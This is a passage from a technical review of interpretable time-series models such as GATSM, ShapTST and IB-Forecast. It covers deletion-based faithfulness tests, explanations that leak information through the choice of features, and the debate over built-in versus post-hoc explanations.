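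One remedy is to add a function for each pair of inputs, which one can still plot as a heat map. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) gives the number of pairs as D(D − 1)/2 for D inputs. The eighty inputs of the Beijing forecaster would therefore need 3,160 heat maps, which would still omit interactions among three or more inputs. Each pair's contribution also belongs to both inputs, so a score for each input again requires a rule for dividing that contribution between them.

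Kim, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, instead let the contributions depend on context. Their network, GATSM, has one curve per variable, which it uses at every time step. Attention then weights the time steps. With one attention head, the contribution of variable m at step u is

(attention weight of step u) × (output weight of variable m) × fₘ(reading).

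GATSM's contributions add up to its output, but its attention weights depend on all variables over the whole history. Kim and colleagues' definition of an additive model for time series allows this dependence, so RETAIN would also qualify. As in RETAIN, a reading's contribution in GATSM leaves out its effect on the attention weights.

The table compares GATSM with a standard transformer and with NATM, which has no attention and uses a separate curve for each variable at each time step. R² is the share of variation explained.

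| Task | Measure | NATM | GATSM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | R² | 0.304 | 0.493 | 0.263 |
| Coarse particles (PM10), Beijing | R² | 0.548 | 0.583 | 0.711 |
| Normal or abnormal heart sounds | AUC | 0.724 | 0.843 | 0.690 |
| Types of astronomical object | Accuracy | 0.452 | 0.570 | 0.679 |
| Aircraft-handling signals | Accuracy | 0.878 | 0.956 | 0.967 |

GATSM had the best average rank of all the models on eight tasks. It clearly beat the transformer only on the energy dataset (137 records) and the heart dataset (409 recordings), the two smallest apart from the hand signals. A restricted model is less likely to overfit on so little data. GATSM fell well behind on the larger Beijing and astronomy datasets. Kim and colleagues attribute such gaps to interactions among several variables, which GATSM cannot learn fully. In *FocusLearn*, Su (2023) also warns that additive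 models may predict far worse than deep networks on time series, and uses a recurrent network and attention alongside the separate modules for each variable.

GATSM's curves for Beijing show particle levels falling when sulphur dioxide or ozone is very high, contrary to what is known about air pollution. Kim and colleagues suggest that such readings were too rare for the network to learn from, or that other variables interfered. Even if the curve is wrong about air pollution, the plot is useful because it shows users how the network will behave.

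Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FreqLens*, add up contributions from cycles instead of variables. Their network learns 32 frequencies, selects eight for each forecast and gives each its own small network. On hourly traffic data, all five training runs found cycles of about 24.6 and 11.8 hours. Chen and colleagues prove that each selected frequency's contribution equals its Shapley value, since adding a term to a sum changes the total by the same amount whatever is already in it. But the final forecast is

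ŷ = α · (sum of frequency contributions) + (1 − α) · (output of a residual network),

and the residual network reads the entire window. The proof covers only the first part. If α were 0.3, most of the weight would be on a part that the frequencies do not explain.

### ShapTST: a transformer that estimates its own Shapley values

A standard transformer's output is not a sum of separate terms, so computing its Shapley values requires many runs on partly hidden inputs. Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, do this computation during training. Their network, ShapTST, has one output for the prediction and another for estimated Shapley values, with one value per cell and class.

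During a first stage of training, the network practises predicting from records with some time steps, variables or cells blanked out. It then learns the explanation from similar blanks. For a random set S of visible cells, let v(S) be the prediction from those cells alone, and let φᵢ be the estimated value of cell i. The loss is

[v(S) − v(nothing visible) − Σ φᵢ over the cells in S]².

The values of the visible cells should therefore add up to the change they cause. When inputs interact, no set of values can do this for every set S of visible cells. If the output is 2AB and both inputs are 1, neither A nor B causes a change alone, but together they cause a change of 2. If A alone, B alone and both together are equally common, the best compromise is 2/3 for each input.

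These estimates add up to 1.33 instead of 2, so ShapTST applies a correction that divides the missing 0.67 equally among the cells. A and B now have 1 each, which is their Shapley value. In a real record, cells that the network ignores also receive a share of the correction. With a gap of 0.5 and 1,000 cells, each cell gains 0.0005. Because the correction makes the sum exact, the exact sum is no evidence that the individual values are right.

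ShapTST has built-in explanations in the sense that the network outputs scores along with its prediction. DLinear computes its forecast by adding up contributions, but ShapTST does not compute its prediction by adding up its scores. The scores are learned estimates of a post-hoc score, and each can depend on the entire record.

Cheng and colleagues compared these estimates with TimeSHAP on four classification datasets. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the scores of deleted inputs and the resulting change in the output, so higher is better.

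| Dataset | TimeSHAP | ShapTST | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReM (physical activities) | 0.650 | 0.688 | 4.4 times |
| EEG-eye (eyes open or closed) | 0.378 | 0.369 | 4.7 times |
| Gas sensor (indoor activity) | 0.889 | 0.890 | 4.4 times |
| Maintenance (hydraulic system) | 0.937 | 0.935 | 3.5 times |

ShapTST is ahead on AReM and the other three results are near ties, but without error bars, the AReM difference could be due to chance. The test also resembles ShapTST's training task, since both depend on whether the scores add up to the effect of hiding inputs. On EEG-eye, neither method explains the predictions well. The results support the claim that a network can learn to produce scores about as good as TimeSHAP's in less time, but they don't show that built-in scores are more faithful.

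The additional training did not reduce accuracy much on any dataset. On AReM, it raised a basic transformer's AUC from 0.922 to 0.949 and lowered a stronger transformer's from 0.975 to 0.972.

Because the scores are available during training, Cheng and colleagues could also penalise the network for assigning a large Shapley value to a noisy ankle sensor. Its performance then fell much less under strong noise but was slightly worse under weak noise. The smaller drop under strong noise suggests that the network relied less on the sensor. A lower score alone would have been weak evidence of this, since the network could learn to assign a small value to a sensor it still used.

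## IB-Forecast: a forecaster that may read only what its mask selects

ShapTST can give an input a low score and still use it. IB-Forecast, a network that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2026, makes this much harder by applying its scores to the input. For every forecast, it computes a mask that marks each small part of the input as open or closed, and it replaces the closed parts with a neutral value before forecasting. The mask also serves as the explanation of the forecast.

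"IB" stands for information bottleneck, the principle that a good summary of data should keep what helps predict a target and as little else as possible.

### From readings to a mask

A forecast of electricity load depends largely on the load's usual level and daily pattern. Zheng and colleagues remove both from the input first, so the mask only has to account for what is unusual about the current window.

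1. **Level and scale.** For each variable, the network subtracts the window's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ.
2. **Season.** It subtracts a learned seasonal profile, a table with a typical value for each variable at each point of the cycle, such as each hour of the day. What remains is the variable's deviation from its usual pattern.
3. **Tokens.** It cuts each variable's deviations into tokens of 12 time steps.
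4. **Gates.** A small transformer, the gate network, reads the tokens and computes an opening probability for each. Tokens with a probability above 0.5 stay open, and the deviations in all the others become zero.
5. **Readout.** A second network forecasts each variable's future deviations from that variable's open tokens. IB-Forecast then adds the seasonal profile for the forecast period, multiplies by σ and adds μ.

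Suppose a variable has a level of 50 and a scale of 10, and its profile value at noon is 1. A noon reading of 68 becomes 1.8 after the first step and 0.8 after the second. If its token closes, the 0.8 becomes 0, as if the reading had been 60, the usual noon value at this level. If the profile value for 6 a.m. the next day is −0.5 and the readout forecasts a deviation of 0.3, the final forecast is 50 + 10 × (−0.5 + 0.3) = 48.

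The standard dataset ETTh1 contains seven hourly series from an electrical transformer. A window of 96 hours gives 56 tokens, and about nine of them are open in Zheng and colleagues' example. Across 512 windows, the gates opened mainly for the latest readings and those from four days earlier, and stayed closed for variables that hardly changed.

### Hard gates and a reading budget

The gates have to be fully open or fully closed. A soft gate of 0.1 would shrink a deviation of 2 to 0.2, but the readout could restore it by multiplying by 10, so a token with a low gate value could still have a large effect. Zheng and colleagues trained a version with soft gates on ETTh1. Its squared error was slightly lower than with hard gates (0.378 against 0.388), but its deletion score, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Keeping only the tokens with the highest gate values no longer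 reproduced the forecast, because all the other tokens had also partly contributed to it.

Hard gates are difficult to train because a tiny change in the gate network's weights usually leaves every gate as it was, so the gradient is usually zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gate scores, but only during training. The noise makes uncertain gates open on some passes and close on others. They compute the forecast with hard gates but adjust the weights as if the gates were smooth.

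The loss has four terms:

loss = squared error + β · Σ KL(p, π) + λ_b · (average p − ρ)² + λ_tv · (changes between neighbouring gates)

Here p is a token's opening probability. The second term pulls each p towards a fixed value π. In the main configuration π is 0.5, which favours neither open nor closed gates, so the third term is what limits how much the forecaster reads. It keeps the average p close to the budget ρ, which the user chooses. With ρ at 0.2 and λ_b at 5, an average p of 0.5 would add 5 × 0.3² = 0.45 to the loss, more than the whole forecasting error on ETTh1. The last term favours open tokens that are next to each other.

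When Zheng and colleagues left out the budget term, the ETTh1 network opened every gate. Its error hardly changed, but a mask with every gate open does not show which inputs matter.

### Forecasting errors

Zheng and colleagues compared IB-Forecast with other interpretable forecasters and with standard networks, including TQNet, a recent network built around a single attention layer. The data came from two electrical transformers, recorded hourly (ETTh1, ETTh2) and every 15 minutes (ETTm1, ETTm2), and from a weather station in Jena, Germany. Each network read 96 time steps and forecast the next 96 to 720. The table shows the mean squared error on standardised data, averaged over four forecast lengths.

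| Network | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Weather | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.438 | 0.381 | 0.383 | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.344 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.456 | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.297 | 0.253 | 0.358 |
| DLinear | 0.456 | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.407 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.581 | 0.448 | 0.487 | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.420 |
| TQNet | 0.441 | 0.378 | 0.377 | 0.277 | 0.242 | 0.343 |

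Overall, IB-Forecast is as accurate as TQNet. Compared with IB-Forecast, the error is 4 per cent higher for PatchDecomp, 18 per cent higher for DLinear and 22 per cent higher for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. Zheng and colleagues used a cut-down version of the Temporal Fusion Transformer, because Lim and colleagues designed the full model to use static and known future inputs, which the benchmarks don't contain.

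The errors in the table may not come from networks with sparse masks. According to their implementation notes, Zheng and colleagues set the budget to 0.2 for their "explanation studies" and relied on the second term of the loss elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they trained networks with budgets from 0.05 to 0.5 and compared them with networks that read the whole input. When the mask selected 13 to 20 per cent of the input, the squared error was at most 3.5 per cent higher and the absolute error about 6 per cent higher. These increases are small, but they are larger than the gap between IB-Forecast and most of the standard networks in the comparison.

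IB-Forecast does less well on data with many variables. Its error was higher than TQNet's by 2.4 per cent on the electricity use of 321 customers, 3.0 per cent on 137 solar power series, and 9.0 per cent on 862 road traffic series. A larger gate network did not reduce the gap on traffic. The design may be responsible. The readout forecasts each variable only from its own tokens, and on datasets this large the gate network also processes each variable separately, so a traffic jam at one sensor cannot affect the forecast for the next sensor along the road.

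### Deletion scores for built-in and post-hoc explanations

Zheng and colleagues then tested the explanations by deletion on 1,024 windows from each of three datasets. For each window, they deleted or kept as many inputs as the mask had opened, which averaged 13.9 per cent of the inputs for ETTh1, 16.8 per cent for ETTm1 and 20.4 per cent for Weather. The table shows comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so higher is better.

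| Explanation | Network explained | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| TIMING | IB-Forecast | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Integrated Gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| Random order | IB-Forecast | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
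| Contributions | DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| Contributions | PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| Attention times selection weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

The mask has the highest score on every dataset. It beats the best post-hoc method by 0.13 on ETTh1, 0.29 on ETTm1 and 0.08 on Weather. On Weather, DLinear scores within 0.01 of the mask. The mask requires no computation beyond the forecast itself, while occlusion took about as long as 46 forecasts and TIMING about as long as 148.

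As the second column of the table shows, all the post-hoc methods explained IB-Forecast, which already computes a short list of the tokens it will use. The test scored them on how well they recovered that list from outside the network. The result shows that, for a network with a hard mask, reading the mask is better than estimating it. It doesn't show that built-in explanations are better than post-hoc explanations of a standard network, because Zheng and colleagues did not run occlusion or TIMING on TQNet or any other standard network.

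The post-hoc methods also ran under different conditions. Occlusion ran on the real network, but Integrated Gradients, TIMING and Dynamask need gradients, which a hard gate blocks, so they ran on a version with soft gates, a slightly different network from the one in the test. This may be why Dynamask did so badly even though Zheng and colleagues gave it 500 optimisation steps, the right budget and the test's own replacement values. For TIMING, they reported the best of three settings on each dataset. With its default settings, it would have scored 0.404 on ETTh1 instead of 0.660.

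### Replacement values that suit the mask

When the test deletes a reading from IB-Forecast's input, it substitutes the usual seasonal value at the current level, the same value a closed gate produces. The readout was trained on such inputs throughout, so the test never gives it an unfamiliar kind of input.

For the other interpretable networks, the test replaced each deleted reading with the window's average. These networks had never trained on windows that are flat except for a few stretches of real data. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's sufficiency on ETTh1 was 2.276, which means that keeping its top inputs moved the forecast more than twice as far as deleting everything. Missing information alone would not normally do that, and a more likely reason is that the LSTM reacted to the sudden jumps between real readings and averages. The score of −1.478 therefore reflects both a poor ranking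 and the network's erratic behavior on altered input, and the test cannot separate the two. Scoring a random ranking of the same network's inputs would have helped to separate them, but the random scores in the table are for IB-Forecast.

A network's behaviour when inputs are deleted can dominate these measures. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by adding a detector of deleted words to a film-review classifier. The classifier behaved as before on complete reviews and gave the same explanations, but on shortened reviews it produced whatever probability would raise the score. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency rose from 0.07 to 0.80 for attention weights, and from −0.05 to 0.77 for randomly chosen words. The highest score without this manipulation was 0.37, from LIME.

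IB-Forecast contains no such detector, and nobody designed it to cheat, but its training teaches it how to respond to the kind of input the test uses. This raises its score for reasons that have little to do with the ranking.

### Exact contributions with low scores

DLinear's contributions are exact, yet it scores only 0.387 on ETTh1. Suppose a linear forecaster gives equal weight to ten equal inputs, and the test selects two of them. Deleting any two moves the forecast by 0.2 of the shift from deleting all ten, and keeping only those two moves it by 0.8. The score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and no other ranking could do better. A forecaster that used only two of the inputs would score 1 with an equally exact explanation.

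Zheng and colleagues make the same point about DLinear, whose influence is spread over the whole window. IB-Forecast is trained to rely on a few inputs, and the same budget sets the number of inputs in the test. PatchDecomp and DLinear are not trained this way, so their scores could be low because they rely on many inputs, even if the contributions assigned to those inputs are correct. Determining whether the low scores come from this or from incorrect contributions would require the best score that any ranking could reach on each network.

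The ablation study also shows that a network can appear more faithful while forecasting less accurately and reading more of its input. Without the seasonal profile, IB-Forecast's error on ETTh1 rose by 10 per cent and its mask opened nearly twice as many tokens, but its deletion score improved from 0.959 to 0.999.

### Influence through level, scale and season

The mask covers only deviations. As in PatchDecomp, every reading in the window also affects the forecast through the level and scale, even if its token is closed. In the earlier example with a level of 50, if the 12 readings of a closed token each rise by 8, the average of the 96 readings rises by 1. The forecast for every future step also rises by 1, ignoring the effects on the scale and on the deviations in the open tokens.

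The deletion test does not measure this effect, because Zheng and colleagues kept the level and scale fixed at their original values. They state this restriction, and claim that the forecast depends only on the mask and the open tokens once the level, scale and season are given. The network reports the level, scale and season alongside the mask.

A hospital's forecast for tomorrow may be high because the whole past week was high. IB-Forecast would express this as a level of, say, 120 patients, perhaps with no open tokens. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show which days raised the average. Users also can't compare the importance of the level with that of an open token, because only the tokens have scores.

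### Planted events and a decoy

To check the mask without deleting anything, Zheng and colleagues generated series in which they knew which readings affected the future. Each of four variables had its own level, scale and 24-step cycle, and about half of them also contained an event that changed the following 24 steps. The event was a short pulse in one version and a longer trend in another. A third version used the pulse and added a decoy, a weaker and noisier copy of it elsewhere in the same series. The table shows each explanation's AUC for distinguishing readings in the real event from all others.

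| Event | IB-Forecast | Occlusion | PatchDecomp | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.549 |
| Pulse with decoy | 0.878 | 0.827 | 0.815 | 0.493 |
| Trend | 0.689 | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.515 |

Occlusion was again used to explain IB-Forecast, and here its results were close to the mask's. The data also suit IB-Forecast because they consist of the same parts into which it divides its input. Its mask found most of the event readings but included many others. On the simple pulse, the mask's average precision was 0.471, compared with 0.755 for PatchDecomp and 0.711 for occlusion. Restricting what IB-Forecast could read also increased its forecast error, which was 0.30, compared with 0.16 for PatchDecomp.

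As in the simulations that tested RETAIN, the answer key marks which inputs matter in the data, not which ones the network used. Zheng and colleagues say that PatchDecomp scored lower on the decoy because its forecasts used the decoy. If so, PatchDecomp's explanation correctly included it.

IB-Forecast avoided the decoy only when β, the weight of the second term of the loss, was 0.1. When β was 0.02, the AUC fell to between 0.09 and 0.36, which means the mask scored the decoy higher than the real pulse. Zheng and colleagues used 0.02 for seven of their eight real datasets. Other settings also differed, so the mask may not fail this way on those datasets, but such a failure would go unnoticed on real data.

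### When the choice of inputs gives away the answer

A network that chooses which inputs to show a predictor can also pass information through the choice itself. Suppose a selector reads a whole record and shows one feature to a predictor, which has to name the class, A or B. The selector shows feature 1 whenever the class is A and feature 2 whenever it is B, although both features are random noise. If feature 1 is 0.3 and feature 2 is −1.2, the predictor receives (0.3, 0) for class A and (0, −1.2) for class B. It ignores the values, checks which position is filled, and is always right. The explanation then identifies a noise variable as the basis for the prediction and omits the features the selector used to determine the class.

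Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call this "encoding" and show that joint training encourages it. A selector and predictor trained together score better when they predict accurately from fewer features, and encoding the class in the choice of features is the most efficient way to do both. They also prove that if the features determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never shows the predictor more than one feature.

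They confirmed this with L2X and INVASE, two existing methods that train a selector and predictor together. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel, which could not contain enough information to tell ten digits apart.

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with features deleted at random. Because the deletions are unrelated to the class, the evaluator can learn only from the remaining values. In the toy case, given that feature 1 is 0.3, it would assign each class a probability of one half. Their remedy, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on inputs with random deletions, and its selector then has to find features from which that predictor can predict the class. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains the predictor and selector together.

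| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

When EVAL-X predicts from the single pixel L2X selects, its accuracy is close to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. REAL-X loses much less accuracy than BASE-X, so most of the difference comes from separating the training. On chest X-rays, L2X recognised an enlarged heart with 75 per cent accuracy, but EVAL-X reached only 54 per cent from the same regions, where guessing gives about 50. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations for 50 X-rays, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08. The rankings concern plausibility, but here they agree with the accuracy figures.

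### Hidden switches

Encoding can be subtler when one feature determines which other feature matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan may best predict whether a patient with chest pain will survive, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the appropriate image. The predictor then infers the result from the kind of image it receives, and troponin never appears in the explanation. In simulations where one feature played the role of troponin, L2X selected that feature in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent, and REAL-X in all of them.

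*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a definition that covers both kinds of case. An explanation encodes if the selector's choice of features gives information about the class beyond what the values of those features give. Let a, b and c be three coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label matches a 90 per cent of the time if c is 1, and matches b 90 per cent of the time if c is 0. The selector shows a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, and never shows c. If a is 1, the label is 1 with a probability of 0.7, because half the time it depends on b instead. But if we also know that the selector chose to show a, then c must be 1 and the probability rises to 0.9, so the explanation encodes.

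By this definition, the remedies of Jethani and colleagues are incomplete. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. But when a limit on the number of features makes that score unattainable, an explanation that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't. REAL-X produced an explanation that encodes when they gave it images with four patches and let it select only one. The colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, and REAL-X always selected the deciding animal picture, never the colour. Their test, STRIPE-X, penalises an explanation for how much the choice of features reveals beyond their values, and it marked REAL-X's explanation as encoding. Computing the penalty requires training more models, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these models can make the test's results misleading.

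EVAL-X also fails to detect deliberate cheating. For film reviews, Hsia and colleagues chose the ten words most typical of whatever label the classifier had predicted, without considering how it had reached that label. EVAL-X reached 83.7 per cent accuracy from those words, close enough to the classifier's 92.5 per cent for them to pass as an honest explanation.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, attribute leakage partly to fixed replacement values. If hidden features are always set to zero, the predictor can learn what a zero in a certain position means. They replace hidden features with random values from the data, so that the predictor cannot easily tell which values are real. This lets the selector and predictor train together and avoids a weakness of REAL-X, whose predictor must handle every possible subset of features. The random values are drawn separately for each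 feature, so they can still look out of place among correlated features. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with strong correlations. Time series might be harder, since 12 unrelated values in a row would stand out in a smooth series.

### Encoding in IB-Forecast

Encoding is possible in IB-Forecast because the gate network and readout train together, the gate network reads tokens that the readout never receives, and the loss rewards closing most tokens. A closed token consists of 12 exact zeros, which real deviations almost never produce, so a nonlinear readout could recognise which gates are closed. Each variable in these experiments has eight tokens, which allow up to 256 patterns, enough for a rough message such as "rising fast".

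Even with a linear readout, in which a zero has no effect, the gate network can encode its own prediction in the choice of tokens. Suppose two tokens contain only noise, with values that contribute 0.5 and −0.5 to the forecast. The gate network could open the first when it predicts a rise and the second when it predicts a fall. The mask would then mark a noise token as important, while the forecast would depend on a closed token that the gate network used to make its prediction.

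Hidden switches are the more likely problem, because the readout forecasts each variable from its own tokens, so one variable can influence another's forecast only through the gates. Suppose a network forecasts air pollution and wind speed, and the latest rise in pollution will continue only in calm weather. The gate network can open the latest pollution token when the wind is weak and close it when the wind is strong. The pollution forecast then depends on the wind, but opening a wind token would not affect that forecast and would use up part of the budget. The mask would therefore show only the pollution readings as important. An open wind token shows only that wind readings matter to the wind forecast. This is a serious limitation for a user who wants to know how much each variable matters to a single target.

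Zheng and colleagues' guarantee does not rule out encoding. They define the explanation as the mask together with the values of the open tokens, and the forecast depends only on these once the level, scale and season are fixed. But the predictor in the toy case also meets this condition, because the selector's choice counts as part of the explanation.

*TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on explaining time-series classifiers that shares three authors with IB-Forecast, described this danger two years earlier. An information bottleneck can favour explanations that merely signal the label, and a network retrained on such explanations may learn to detect the signal. *TimeX++* avoids this by evaluating each explanation with the original classifier, which took no part in the training. IB-Forecast has no independent network to evaluate its masks, since its readout learns from the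 masks themselves, and Zheng and colleagues report no test for encoding.

The deletion results give some indirect evidence on whether the network relies on a code. If the gates had stayed fixed during the test, deleting all the open tokens would have had the same effect as deleting everything (comprehensiveness of 1), and deleting the closed ones would have changed nothing (sufficiency of 0). Sufficiency was actually 0.069 on ETTh1, 0.133 on ETTm1 and 0.077 on Weather, most likely because the gate network ran again on the altered input and made different choices. If so, the closed tokens together account for a shift of about 7 to 13 per cent of the maximum, all of it through the gates. That shift is too large to call the closed tokens irrelevant, but too small for a network that relies mainly on a code. In the toy case, resetting the hidden features would remove the information the selector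 used to choose, and the prediction would often change completely.

These averages could hide a switch that matters on only a few days. A more direct test, modeled on EVAL-X, would be to train a separate forecaster on inputs with tokens closed at random, then give it the tokens that IB-Forecast selects. If its error were much higher than IB-Forecast's, the choice of tokens would probably carry information that their values lack. A user can also occlude the closed tokens of a single forecast while holding the level and scale fixed. Any change in the forecast reveals an influence that the mask leaves out.

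## The argument over which kind of explanation deserves more trust

IB-Forecast's mask beat post-hoc scores in deletion tests, whereas several post-hoc methods beat IMV-LSTM's attention scores. Such results depend on the network and the test, so they can't show which kind of explanation is more trustworthy in general. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a general argument for built-in explanations.

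### Rudin's argument

Rudin is concerned with decisions that can do serious harm, such as those on bail, parole and medical treatment. The argument runs as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot always agree with the model. If it did, it would equal the model, and one could use the explanation instead.
2. People cannot rely on an explanation that sometimes disagrees. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user doesn't know when.
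3. Interpretable models need not be less accurate.
4. People should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A model fitted to another model's outputs can reproduce them from different inputs.

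COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

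### Copies and summaries

The first premise depends on Rudin's definition of an explanation as a separate model that should replicate most of the black box's behaviour. LIME matches this definition, but occlusion does not. The statement "replacing this heart rate with the average lowers the predicted risk by 0.2" can be exactly true, yet nobody could use it to compute another patient's risk. An attribution summarises the model without reproducing it, as an average does for a list of numbers. Occlusion would also have avoided ProPublica's mistake because it only replaces inputs that the model receives, but it requires access to the model.

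Rudin accepts that many methods produce summaries, and proposes calling them "summary statistics" or "trends" so that nobody mistakes them for an account of the computation. Rudin also objects that these summaries leave out too much. A map of the parts of an image that a classifier uses can be nearly the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Similarly, a doctor can't tell from a high score for last night's heart rate whether the network responded to its level, its rise or its irregularity.

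Both points also count against many built-in explanations. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights don't reproduce the whole network either, and they don't show how it uses a heavily weighted variable. The first premise favours models that a person can read as a whole, such as the three rules. Rudin allows for a spectrum between these and models with only light constraints, but the guarantee of faithfulness weakens as the constraints loosen. Even DLinear, whose arithmetic is completely visible, can have 336 coefficients for one forecast step, far more than the limit of about seven items that Rudin cites for what people can handle at once.

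### Explanations that are sometimes wrong

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, respond to the second premise by arguing that people already rely on imperfect explanations. An expert's stated reasons often differ from the process that led to the judgement, and scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false. On this view, a post-hoc explanation is useful if it helps a doctor anticipate the system's behaviour.

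Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because it loses information about the model. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of the input. If an explanation's errors were confined to patients with very few measurements, a hospital could rely on it for everyone else. Rudin's concern about explanations that are right 90 per cent of the time is most serious when the errors could affect any patient.

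A user can also test an attribution for a particular prediction by changing the highest-ranked inputs and running the network again. The difficulties with replacement values remain, but this is better than trusting an average agreement rate. Rudin's concern about extra work also remains, because the user has to find faults in both a model and its explanation.

### Accuracy

Rudin supports the third premise with a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions. This improved the predictions significantly, but a comparison on a fixed benchmark would not measure that improvement.

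Rudin makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. A raw time series often lacks such features. *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (2021) gives the example of SAPS-II and APACHE, two scores for the risk of death in intensive care. Clinicians can work through them easily, but the scores use average or worst readings and do not capture how a patient changes during the stay. The paper proposes a linear model that takes better summaries of the series as its inputs.

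Results for neural networks are mixed. GATSM did much worse than a transformer on Beijing air-quality data, while IB-Forecast was about as accurate as the best standard network. *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network that adds up one contribution per segment of a series rivals the leading classifiers in accuracy. The third premise is therefore true of some time-series tasks and false of others, and finding out which requires training both kinds of model. Rudin's weaker proposal would require this comparison.

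Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin considers a flawed model worse than the effort of building an interpretable one.

### The case for post-hoc methods

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that built-in explanations must pass the same tests as post-hoc ones. They base this on the case of attention, which researchers had treated as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on it. Xie and colleagues, who favour built-in explanations, caution that an exact decomposition shows what the model relied on, even if that was background noise, so a faithful explanation doesn't mean the prediction is sound.

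Post-hoc methods let a hospital choose the most accurate network and then explain it. But few of these methods may be usable. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), a reproducibility study, found KernelSHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for clinical time series and several other methods too unreliable to trust. It found attention efficient and effective when used properly.

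Users can also apply several post-hoc methods to the same prediction, which Hatherley and colleagues recommend as protection against misleading explanations. Disagreement between the methods is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because methods can share a fault. If occlusion and a Shapley method both replace air pressure with zero, the same impossible input can distort both results. Users can apply these checks to a network with built-in scores too.

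*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the programming language Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two sensors carry nearly the same signal, and two equally accurate networks differ in which sensor they rely on more. A faithful ranking has to change from one network to the other, a stable ranking has to stay the same, and a complete ranking has to place one sensor above the other. The same conflict arises for rankings learned during training.

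### Attributions that say little about small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers users who want to know how a small change in an input would affect the output. A doctor might ask whether a slightly higher blood pressure would raise a patient's predicted risk. The paper's theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Suppose a model f has a single input x, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), which doesn't show whether the output would rise or fall if x increased slightly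 from 1.

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 + distance between x and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |

The first two models have the same score, but a small increase in x raises one output and lowers the other. The first and third respond identically to small changes in x near 1, but their scores are 1 and 0. The score compares the output with a distant baseline, whereas the user is asking about small changes near the current input. The problem extends to models with many inputs because, by linearity, adding functions of the other inputs doesn't change the score for x.

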